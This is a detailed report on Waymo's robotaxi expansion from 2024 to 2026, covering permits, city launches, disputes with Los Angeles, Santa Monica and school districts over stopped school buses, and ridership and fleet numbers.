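# Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and further US cities, 2024 to 2026

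## How Waymo opens a new city, and where it stood in early 2024

Waymo is an American company, owned mostly by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that runs robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software with no human driver in the car. Riders order a car through an app and pay a fare, as with Uber. At the start of 2024 Waymo ran two such services, in Phoenix, Arizona, and San Francisco. The Phoenix service had been open to the public since 2020. Paid driverless rides in San Francisco began in August 2023, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses such rides in the state, issued *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), letting Waymo carry passengers throughout the city at all hours. Los Angeles followed in 2024, Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and about ten more cities in 2026.

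### The steps, as San Diego went through them

Waymo follows roughly the same steps in each new city. It maps the streets and tests with an employee at the wheel, then removes that employee and lets its own staff ride. It then invites members of the public in batches, and finally opens the service to anyone who has the app. San Diego went through all these steps between January 2025 and October 2026.

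Waymo's first cars in a new city came on a test visit. On January 29, 2025, the company announced visits to more than ten cities, starting with San Diego and Las Vegas. According to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo to Test Autonomous Driving Technology in New Cities* (2025), it planned to send fewer than ten vehicles at a time and to begin with manual driving through the densest and most complex parts of each city, including freeways. A safety operator, an employee who can take over the driving, was to be at the wheel at all times. A test visit did not commit Waymo to starting a taxi service in that city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Road Trip Visiting 10+ Cities in 2025* (2025) offered only a guess that service would start in about three new cities that year.

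On November 3, 2025, Waymo said it would serve San Diego in 2026. It began driving there the same day with Jaguar and Zeekr cars, as Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*. Each deployment starts with mapping, because the cars use the map to track their location. Waymo also said in *From the road* (2025) that it was training local first responders and working to extend its permits.

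Testing with a safety operator took the longest. Vigil (2026) wrote in *Waymo nearly ready to launch driverless service in San Diego* that by July 2026 Waymo cars had been all over central San Diego for more than a year, always with drivers. That period began well before November 2025, so it must include the earlier visits.

On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that it would "soon" remove the safety operator in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as riders at first. It gave no start date. Coffey (2026) reported in *Waymo is here in San Diego* that the driverless taxis were in the city on August 24 but the public could not hail one. The employee stage therefore lasted eight weeks at most. Waymo (2026) also describes a formal safety review of its driving system before deployment on public roads. The company has published the acceptance criteria,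 but the review is internal and is in addition to any state requirements.

Waymo carried its first public riders in San Diego on September 1, 2026, according to the company and KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). Denver and Tampa opened the same day. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each of the three cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), and the company let them in gradually. It had done the same in February in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, where it invited "select riders" first and added others on a rolling basis, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).

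San Diego opened to anyone with the app on October 14, 2026, six weeks after the first invitations. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) records that San Antonio opened fully on the same day, about eight months after its first invited riders in February. A "launch" can mean either the first invitations or the full opening, so counts of cities can differ. The 14 cities that Waymo counted on September 1 included three where most people who wanted a ride could not yet get one.

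### Who has to give permission

In California, two state agencies must approve a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars may use public roads. The company's application describes its "operational design domain", which is where and under what conditions its cars are designed to drive. The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident or injury. To expand into a larger area, the company must first amend its application and get the DMV's approval.

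The CPUC then decides whether the company may carry the public in those cars and charge for it. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* page lists pilot and deployment programs, each with one version for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without. Companies may charge for rides under the deployment programs, which the commission authorized in 2020, but not under the pilot programs, which date from 2018. To offer driverless rides, a company must also submit a passenger safety plan. The plan must cover, among other things, how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during the trip, what happens if someone hostile approaches, and how all this works for a rider who is blind or has limited mobility.

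The commissioners vote on a company's first application for paid driverless service. After that, an expansion that materially affects the safety plan needs only staff approval. Staff treat the review as a technical check of whether the revised plan meets the commission's existing rules.

The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for San Diego. The DMV approved the larger area on November 21, 2025. Waymo applied to the CPUC on January 28, 2026, and staff approved the application six and a half months later, on August 14, effective the same day. The equivalent application for Los Angeles took six weeks in early 2024, and the one that added San José took just under eight weeks in 2025. San Diego took longer partly because staff asked Waymo on May 1 for more detail on how it stops minors from riding alone and how it protects riders during a major disruption.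 Waymo answered within two weeks, and approval took another three months.

The employee rides that Waymo announced in July apparently did not have to wait for a CPUC permit. The CPUC has explained that the permit is required for carriers that transport "members of the public", and the DMV had given its approval eight months before the announcement.

San Diego had no vote. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the buses and trolleys and regulates the city's taxis, filed a protest with the CPUC. It feared that stalled robotaxis would block streets and trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether such a service comes to them. Its Taxicab Advisory Committee filed a separate protest over jobs and small businesses. Twenty-nine organizations and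 individuals wrote in support, including chambers of commerce, groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

CPUC staff set both protests aside without ruling on whether they were right. Under the commission's rules, a protest can succeed by showing, for instance, that the application contains material errors or would break the law, but not by objecting to a policy the commission has already adopted. Waymo had made the same point in its reply, noting that the commission had earlier declined to give cities a veto because it would create a patchwork of local rules. Staff referred questions of road safety to the DMV and local control to a separate rulemaking.

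A transit agency can therefore object, but approval for a particular city does not depend on its objection. The rulemaking had not changed that by September 2026, when Commissioner Matthew Baker put forward the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The proposal would have no legal effect unless the commission voted for it. It covered permit exemptions and reinstatement, changes of operating area, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not a general veto for cities.

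Texas, Georgia and Florida also set the rules at state level and limit what their cities can do, an arrangement known as state preemption. Waymo therefore faces one set of rules across several markets in the same state, such as Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin in Texas. Some other places, most prominently Washington, DC, have no law that allows driverless service. Waymo can map and test there but cannot reach the later steps until legislators act.

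### What the public numbers measure

Waymo's own announcements are the only source that covers every city. The company usually reports paid rides per week, but it does so at irregular intervals and as one total, so readers can't tell how a particular market is doing. Its other figures tend to be just as broad. When San Diego opened fully, Waymo reported "hundreds of thousands of riders" across San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, although San Antonio had been taking riders for about seven months longer than the other two.

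The filings that companies must make to the CPUC every quarter are far more detailed, but they cover only California. They give each month's completed trips, passengers and miles, and separate the miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a rider aboard. Abdelhalim (2026) used these figures in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* to calculate that about 54% of Waymo's miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025 had a passenger in the car. The rest were empty miles. Waymo has never had to announce that figure, and outsiders could not have calculated it without the filings.

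Much of the rest is blacked out. Companies can claim that data are confidential, and the CPUC posts redacted versions while it reviews those claims, according to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page. In a 2026 filing, Waymo voluntarily disclosed some data on stopped cars but said it was not giving up its claim to keep such data confidential in the quarterly reports.

Published figures can also change. In January 2023 Waymo corrected reports that had left out trips by guests of its employees, and in April 2024 it corrected one that had overcounted citations and collisions.

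The trip totals in these filings also include some unpaid trips. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, about 96% of Waymo's trips in California in 2025 carried a fare.

The firmest figures for the size of Waymo's fleet come from recalls. A recall is a formal safety correction that a company files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. For Waymo it usually means a software update. The filing includes the number of vehicles affected, which is close to the size of the whole fleet on one date if every car runs the faulty software. That number excludes unaffected cars, and it doesn't show how many cars were carrying riders or in which cities. A new figure becomes available only when Waymo files another recall.

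Journalists and independent trackers fill the gaps with estimates, mostly by reworking the same filings, and their totals are easy to misread. Platform Aeronaut, a site that imports the CPUC data, lists 320 vehicle identifiers for Waymo in the spring of 2024 and only 87 in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell because Waymo's main filing for the later quarter contained no identifiers, not because the fleet shrank. The 87 came from a smaller filing for the pilot program. Platform Aeronaut describes its count as a lower bound. Its page *California CPUC AV Reporting* notes that California, unlike Texas, publishes no current list of active vehicles.

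One "quarter" in the series covers four months, September to December 2024, because the reporting periods changed. Growth into that quarter looks faster than it was, so the monthly figures are safer for comparisons.

### The position in early 2024

Platform Aeronaut shows 77,242 Waymo trips in California in January 2024, 74,233 in February and 83,851 in March. That is between 17,000 and 19,000 a week, nearly flat over the winter. In January the cars drove about 427,000 miles in passenger service, with a rider aboard for a little under half of them. This was better than in August 2023, the first month of paid service, when Abdelhalim puts the share at 36%. The average ride was about 2.7 miles.

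The fleet behind these trips was small. The filing for December 2023 to February 2024 lists 154 vehicle identifiers, which is again a minimum. All of these figures exclude Phoenix because the filings cover only California, so they understate Waymo's total operations by an unknown amount.

In early 2024, San Francisco had not yet reached the last of the steps that San Diego would later complete. The service area, where cars pick up and drop off riders, covered the whole city, but new riders had to join a waiting list until the middle of 2024. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion into parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula on January 11, and the CPUC (2024) did the same on March 1.

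## Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, 2024 and 2025

Los Angeles was Waymo's third robotaxi city, and riders there book through the company's own app. In Austin and Atlanta, which followed in 2025, riders can get a Waymo car only through Uber.

### Los Angeles opens over the city's objections

On March 1, 2024, the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in parts of Los Angeles County. Five parties had protested, including the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT), San Mateo County and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. The approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (Curtis, 2024), also records 81 responses in support from chambers of commerce, cycling groups, disability organizations and others.

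LADOT argued that expansion without local oversight would harm Los Angeles. It wanted more data on the cars, in a standard format, and a standard procedure to help police take a car out of self-driving mode. It also asked the CPUC to wait until the state legislature had decided on Senate Bill 915, which would have given cities more control. Mayor Karen Bass had told the CPUC the previous November that cities like Los Angeles had "little to no input", as LAist reported.

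Other protests were mostly about procedure. South San Francisco took no position on the expansion but wanted the public to be able to testify. San Mateo County first wrote that Waymo had not spoken to its leaders, but later corrected this to say that the company had met three county supervisors and the county executive.

CPUC staff rejected all five protests on much the same grounds that they later used in San Diego. They also refused to hold hearings, because no protester had identified a disputed fact that a hearing could resolve. Critics thought the state should have examined Waymo's record more closely. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024) mentions a recent recall that came after two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while it was being towed.

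LADOT and San Mateo County then took the matter to the commissioners. On June 20 the commissioners found no error in the staff approval, and on October 17 they refused LADOT a rehearing. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) gives the main reason: the commission's 2020 decision to allow paid driverless rides applied anywhere in California, so the commission did not have to reconsider safety for each new city. LADOT had also wanted the commission to wait for a San Francisco lawsuit and a federal investigation. The commission replied that no court had halted its program and that neither NHTSA nor the DMV had withdrawn Waymo's authority to drive. A rehearing only corrects legal errors, so the order does not settle whether LADOT's practical worries about Los Angeles were justified.

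Waymo began giving free rides on a promotional tour in October 2023, and people in Los Angeles took more than 15,000 of them in five months. On March 14, 2024, it began admitting selected people from a waiting list of more than 50,000. They could ride within a 63-square-mile area from Santa Monica to downtown, at first for free, according to *Scaling Waymo One safely across four cities this year* (Waymo, 2024). Paid rides began on April 10 with 50 cars, according to The Washington Times (2024).

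Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to anyone with the app on November 12, 2024, as Liedtke (2024) confirmed in *Waymo's robotaxis now open to anyone who wants a driverless ride*. By then the service area had grown to nearly 80 square miles and the waiting list to about 300,000 people. Going from the first selected riders to a full opening took eight months in Los Angeles and would later take six weeks in San Diego. In *Waymo One is now open to all in Los Angeles*, Waymo (2024) reported that 98% of local riders in a recent survey were satisfied. The survey covered only riders, but some of the strongest complaints in the area came from people who lived next to the cars.

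### Burned cars and a dispute over charging

On June 8, 2025, during protests in downtown Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, people set fire to at least five Waymo cars. Waymo removed its cars from downtown and suspended rides there. The setback to the company was temporary, and by the end of 2025 it was providing more paid rides across all its cities than before the fires. That total does not show how quickly ridership in Los Angeles recovered.

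A longer dispute concerns where the cars charge. In November 2024, the month of the full opening, Waymo began using two lots run by the charging company Voltera Power. They are on Broadway in Santa Monica, a separate city at the western end of the service area. Neighbors complained of reversing beeps, humming, late-night noise from workers, flashing lights and traffic in the alley, according to Hall (2026) in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*. Some called the situation "a circus", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'*. Protesters repeatedly tried to block the cars, and Waymo unsuccessfully sought a restraining order against one resident, according to Newswav's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*.

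In November 2025 the city council voted 6-0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and order them to close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo did not comply. It sued the city on December 17, and the city countersued a week later.

Waymo argues that its use of the lots is lawful and that the city approved the permits knowing the lots would operate around the clock. It also says it has spent money on noise barriers and software updates and has changed how the cars behave there. The city says it welcomes robotaxis, but people living beside the lots cannot sleep. It tried direct talks with Waymo, formal requests and mediation before going to court.

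In the first ruling, on July 27, 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips barred Waymo from operating its Santa Monica charging lots overnight until the trial. Phillips accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic but found their efforts insufficient to end the nuisance, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* reported. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day.

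That ban lasted less than three weeks. On August 14 the Court of Appeal suspended it before hearing the city's side, as the City of Santa Monica stresses in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). In September, after both sides had filed their arguments, the court extended the suspension until the end of the appeal. The order only puts the ban on hold, although Hall describes this as overturning the earlier ruling. As of mid-September 2026, Waymo could charge its cars there all night, and the trial on whether the lots are a nuisance had not yet begun.

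Santa Monica cannot refuse the ride service, but it can use nuisance law against the lots the service depends on. This may be more useful to a city that fails to persuade the CPUC.

### Austin and Atlanta, through Uber

Waymo first planned to open Austin much as it had opened Los Angeles. In March 2024 it was giving its employees driverless rides across 43 square miles of Austin. It invited residents to join a waiting list and promised a public service later that year. During 2024, however, it agreed with Uber to offer rides in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber's app, and the Austin service opened on March 4, 2025. The companies already had a looser arrangement in Phoenix, where Uber had offered Waymo cars since October 2023, according to *Waymo on Uber* (2025).

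When a rider in Austin orders an UberX, Uber Green, Comfort or Comfort Electric, Uber may match them with a Waymo, an electric Jaguar, at no extra cost. Before the car sets off, the rider can accept it or switch to a car with a human driver. Riders can improve their chances of getting a robotaxi by choosing that preference in the app's settings (Uber, 2025). Once the car arrives, they use the Uber app to unlock it, open the trunk and start the trip. The app does not ask for a tip, according to Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025).

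Waymo's software drives the cars. Waymo also tests them, provides roadside assistance and handles some rider support. Uber is responsible for cleaning, charging, inspecting and repairing the cars and for running the depots. It pays Avomo, formerly called Moove Cars, to do this work. Uber bought a 30% stake in Avomo in 2021. Waymo and Uber share the costs and revenue but have declined to disclose the split, according to *Waymo is now available exclusively on Uber in Austin*.

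The Austin service covered 37 square miles at first, from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis, slightly less than the area where Waymo's employees had been riding a year earlier. Atlanta opened on June 24, 2025, with 65 square miles that included downtown, Buckhead and Capitol View. The cars ran at all hours, but there were few of them. Uber would not assign a Waymo car to a trip that started or ended outside the area, which ruled out the airport, according to TipRanks.

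Waymo hoped that working with a partner would let it expand faster. Axios pointed out that Waymo's expertise is in self-driving technology, not in running a ride-hailing network or a fleet. In Los Angeles, Waymo had to admit riders in batches as it added cars. In Austin, any Uber customer in the area could be matched with a Waymo on the first day, and Uber could send a human driver if there were too few robotaxis or a trip left the service area.

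In return, Waymo shares the revenue and gives up much of its direct contact with riders. Riders who order from Waymo's own app in Los Angeles get a Waymo, while those in Austin who prefer one may still get a human driver, and may come to think of the robotaxi as just another kind of Uber.

Uber gets driverless cars without having to develop the technology, and it is the only app that offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. But it is also responsible for the depots, and it relies on a supplier that competes with it for riders in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Outsiders don't know how the companies divide the revenue, so they can't tell which has the better deal.

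### Cars that passed stopped school buses

Schools in Austin and Atlanta complained about the driving, which Waymo had kept under its own control. Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

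The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its bus camera recordings. Its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. But the recordings showed that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

By November 20 the district had found 19 cases. In one, according to the district's letter, quoted in Government Technology, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, 2025). Four days later NHTSA's head of defect investigations wrote to ask Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and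 whether it would file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo refused to suspend service but agreed to a recall. It had found a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said it believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. The recall covered software released from August 20, 2025 until the corrected version of November 5. Waymo told the regulator that the fault had caused no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

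Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. It had finished updating their software on November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), so any test of the fix has to start from that date.

The district's count of violations rose to 20 in early December and 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were using the buses. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools made a similar request. On January 23, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation.

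One of the January cases involved a remote agent's mistake, which the software update could not have prevented by itself. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then contacted remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere help cars that are unsure how to proceed, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

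Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and there was no crash, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet determine the probable cause. Human drivers break this law too, but a single incident can't show whether they do so more or less often than Waymo.

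In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall had fixed the defect. In the agency's view, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query, which is not a finding that the fix failed, will also examine what caused the later incidents.

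Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. The 24 Austin cases known by January can hardly account for the majority that came after the fix, since the district had already found 19 of them by November 20. NHTSA has apparently counted many incidents that the district had not reported by January, whether from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

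Waymo responds that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That may mean that its cars have improved, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, so the absence of citations does not show that the violations have stopped.

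## More cities in 2026, and how fast rides and the fleet grew

Waymo kept expanding to new cities while federal agencies investigated the school bus cases. It added ten cities in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of fifteen, although most of the new services started small.

### From Miami to Las Vegas

Waymo's first new city in 2026 was Miami, where it started service in January and opened it to everyone on April 15. In February, the company began offering rides by invitation in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to the Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).

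The wait for a full opening varied a lot between cities. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas on August 4 and in Houston on August 20, after carrying nearly 150,000 invited riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. San Antonio followed in October. Nashville's wait was shorter, with the first invited riders in April and a full opening on June 25. Waymo said people there would be able to order its cars through Lyft's app as well as its own later in the year.

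Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed on September 1, and Las Vegas on September 14. Waymo started in Las Vegas with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had already begun paid rides there in August, and Tesla had been in Tampa since July, though with very few cars, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*.

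Las Vegas was Waymo's fifteenth city by the company's own count, but other counts differ, partly because writers use "launch" for different steps. In July, *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) described driverless rides for employees. Two months later, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) used the same headline for the first public rides.

Another reason is that the San Francisco Bay Area can be counted as one market or two. Herger counted San José separately from San Francisco, and so called Las Vegas the sixteenth metropolitan area.

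Waymo has also been imprecise about who can ride. On July 8 Waymo (2026) said anyone could download the app and order a car in "over 10 cities". Quartz (2026) listed eleven cities at that time, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still admitting riders by invitation, so at most eight were open to everyone.

### How the launches compare with the plans

Waymo expanded to more cities in 2026 than its plans of late 2025 had implied. In November 2025, InsideEVs' *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* counted at least 12 US cities by the end of 2026, based on the company's announcements. Waymo passed that number on September 1, 2026. Waymo (2025) had promised Las Vegas for the summer, and service opened there a week before the season ended. The company announced Detroit on the same day it announced Las Vegas but, as The Robot Report noted, gave no date, and Detroit had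 not opened by late October 2026.

In February 2026, Waymo was aiming to expand to eight more cities, including Las Vegas, Washington, Detroit and Boston, according to the Associated Press. Of those four, only Las Vegas had opened by late October, and a bill to allow driverless service in Washington had failed.

Waymo also said in February that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter*). If "expand" meant carrying passengers, Waymo was far behind, because it had added nine US cities since that announcement and was still planning rides in London and Tokyo.

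Waymo also grew in cities it already served. In May, it was expanding its service areas to more than 1,400 square miles across 11 cities. In late October, it began adding nearly 250 more square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The new Los Angeles zone extends down the coast to Torrance, and the San Diego zone extends north to La Jolla. Most of the cities that opened in 2026 have service areas of 50 or 60 square miles, so the October expansion was about as large as four or five launches.

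### Paid rides per week

Waymo reported 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, twice as many as in April 2025 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In April, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai, said the total had passed 500,000 (2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Three months later, he talked about Waymo's newest vehicle but gave no new weekly total (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

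| Date | Paid rides per week | Cities with public riders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| April 2026 | over 500,000 | 11 |

Weekly rides grew fivefold in the first 11 months of this series, doubling about every 4.7 months, then doubled only once in the next 11 months. Waymo still added more weekly rides in the second period (250,000) than in the first (200,000). Since early 2025, growth has looked more linear than exponential.

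Waymo's goal is one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. To meet it, Waymo had to double its weekly rides in the nine months after March, and the previous doubling had taken eleven months. If weekly rides kept growing at the previous year's monthly percentage rate, they would reach about 880,000 by the end of December and one million in February 2027. If Waymo instead kept adding about 23,000 weekly rides each month, as it had over the previous year, it would end 2026 near 700,000. Both projections assume that growth did not slow after March, but it slowed in California.

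### The summer dip in California

Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in California from July to September 2026, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took the figures from Robotaxi Tracker's compilation of the CPUC filings. Weekly rides averaged about 330,400 at their April peak, 315,000 in June and 288,000 across July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. September's total of 1,528,823 rides was Waymo's highest monthly figure in the state.

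Ridership in September 2026 was 50% higher than in September 2025. It rose 53% for the quarter as a whole, but Hubbard considers the September comparison fairer because the Los Angeles protests had depressed ridership in the summer of 2025. September ridership was only about 8% higher than in April.

Hubbard links the dip to a pause in freeway driving. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and began gradually restoring access at the end of July. Hubbard does not say why Waymo stopped. Many longer trips take more time without freeways, so some riders would presumably choose another way to travel.

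Before the new figures came out, Hubbard had suggested testing this explanation by checking whether rides and average trip length recovered once the freeways were back. Both did, with trips averaging 4.25 miles in the third quarter, up from 3.93 in the second.

The test is not conclusive, though. Trips were longer than the 4.0 miles recorded in May, even though freeways were unavailable for the first month of the quarter and only partly available after that, so something else must have lengthened them. Hubbard suggests a larger service area and airport trips. A seasonal lull could also explain some of the fall in rides. The previous summer was weak too, although Hubbard cites an earlier analysis by Matthew Raifman that attributed that to the protests.

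### More driving with nobody aboard

Rides fell by 3%, but Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, about 5 million (18%) more than in the previous quarter. More than 4 million of the extra miles were empty, which raised the share of empty miles from 41.1% to 47.9%.

Raifman found that the share of miles with a passenger aboard rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured. It has since fallen to about 52%, losing roughly half of that gain, and is now slightly below Abdelhalim's earlier average of 54%.

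Hubbard offers three possible explanations, which could all be true. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained riders. It may have been sending cars to areas where it was preparing to start service. Or the cars may have been badly distributed while the freeways were only partly open.

Miles driven with no ride assigned rose fastest, by half in one quarter. A growing fleet during two slow months could easily have caused this. Longer drives to reach riders cannot be the reason, because these miles exclude the drive to a pickup.

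Some evidence also supports the expansion explanation. In August the CPUC approved service across 18 counties, and Waymo's filing for the quarter lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796 in five counties. But the public version leaves out the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new territory the cars were using.

Next quarter's data should help show which explanation is right. If the share of empty miles falls now that the freeways are open and rides are at a record, the summer was probably the cause. If it stays near 48%, Waymo more likely has too many cars for its riders, or is still moving cars into new areas.

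Empty driving also takes up employees' time. Remote assistance helped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the spring. Because the cars drove more miles for fewer rides, the rate per 100 rides rose from roughly 3.3 to 4.

Collisions, by contrast, fell from 291 to 201. The CPUC counts any contact as a collision, however minor. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of data the CPUC has published in this format. Extra empty miles could lower the per-mile rate without making a passenger's trip safer, but collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

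### The fleet, and how busy each car is

In early 2024 Waymo's California filing listed at least 154 cars. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles nationwide, and the national fleet was still about that size in February 2026. By May it had grown to about 4,000, according to Alvarez, who cites US safety filings. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) also put it at 4,000 in October. Both figures are rounded, so the fleet could have changed by a few hundred cars between May and October, but it evidently grew much more slowly after May than before.

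*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September 1 that add up to at least 3,800 cars. About four-fifths of them were in the five older markets, with more than 1,200 in the Bay Area, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta. Among the cities that opened in 2026, Miami had more than 200 cars, Nashville and Dallas had about 100 each, and Orlando and Houston had more than 50 each. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. The fleet grew by about a third in 2026, while the number of cities tripled.

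Herger also estimates that Waymo gives about 4 million rides a month nationwide, or over 900,000 a week, which would be close to the company's goal. This is almost certainly too high, because Herger divides 1.4 million monthly rides among the Bay Area's 1,200 cars and applies that rate to the whole fleet. But 1.4 million was the monthly average for all of California in the second quarter, and the state has at least 2,100 cars.

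A better estimate starts from California's 357,000 weekly rides in September. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national total would have been about 650,000 a week, but cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer riders, which would lower the total. If California instead still had its April share of national rides, about two-thirds, the total would have been 540,000. That is probably too low, because Waymo has since opened four cities and only one of them is in California. The September figure was therefore probably between 540,000 and 650,000. To reach one million by the end of December, Waymo would have had to increase weekly rides by more than half in three months.

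Each car gives roughly 20 rides a day on average. Five hundred thousand rides a week is about 71,000 a day, and the March fleet had between 3,000 and 4,000 cars, so each car gave about 18 to 24 rides a day. The California figure for September is about 24. These averages include cars that were charging or under repair, so a car in service all day would have given more rides.

At 4,000 cars, one million rides a week would require about 36 rides per car per day, far more than Waymo has managed. At 8,000 cars, it would require 18, which is realistic. DiMauro reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

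The target for 2026 looks harder to meet than the one for 2027. To go from 4,000 to 8,000 cars between October 19 and the end of December, Waymo would have to add about 55 a day. Adding the remaining 12,000 in 2027 would require about 33 a day. Between February and May 2026, when the fleet was growing quickly, Waymo added about 11 a day.

Fleet growth depends heavily on the Ojai, a roomier electric vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, which is due to replace the aging Jaguars. Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet shortly before the September launches, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*. A third model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, was still driving with a safety operator in July. A bigger fleet also needs more people to assist the cars remotely, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of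 2027*. The empty miles in California suggest that adding cars does not by itself bring in riders.

### Who is paying for it

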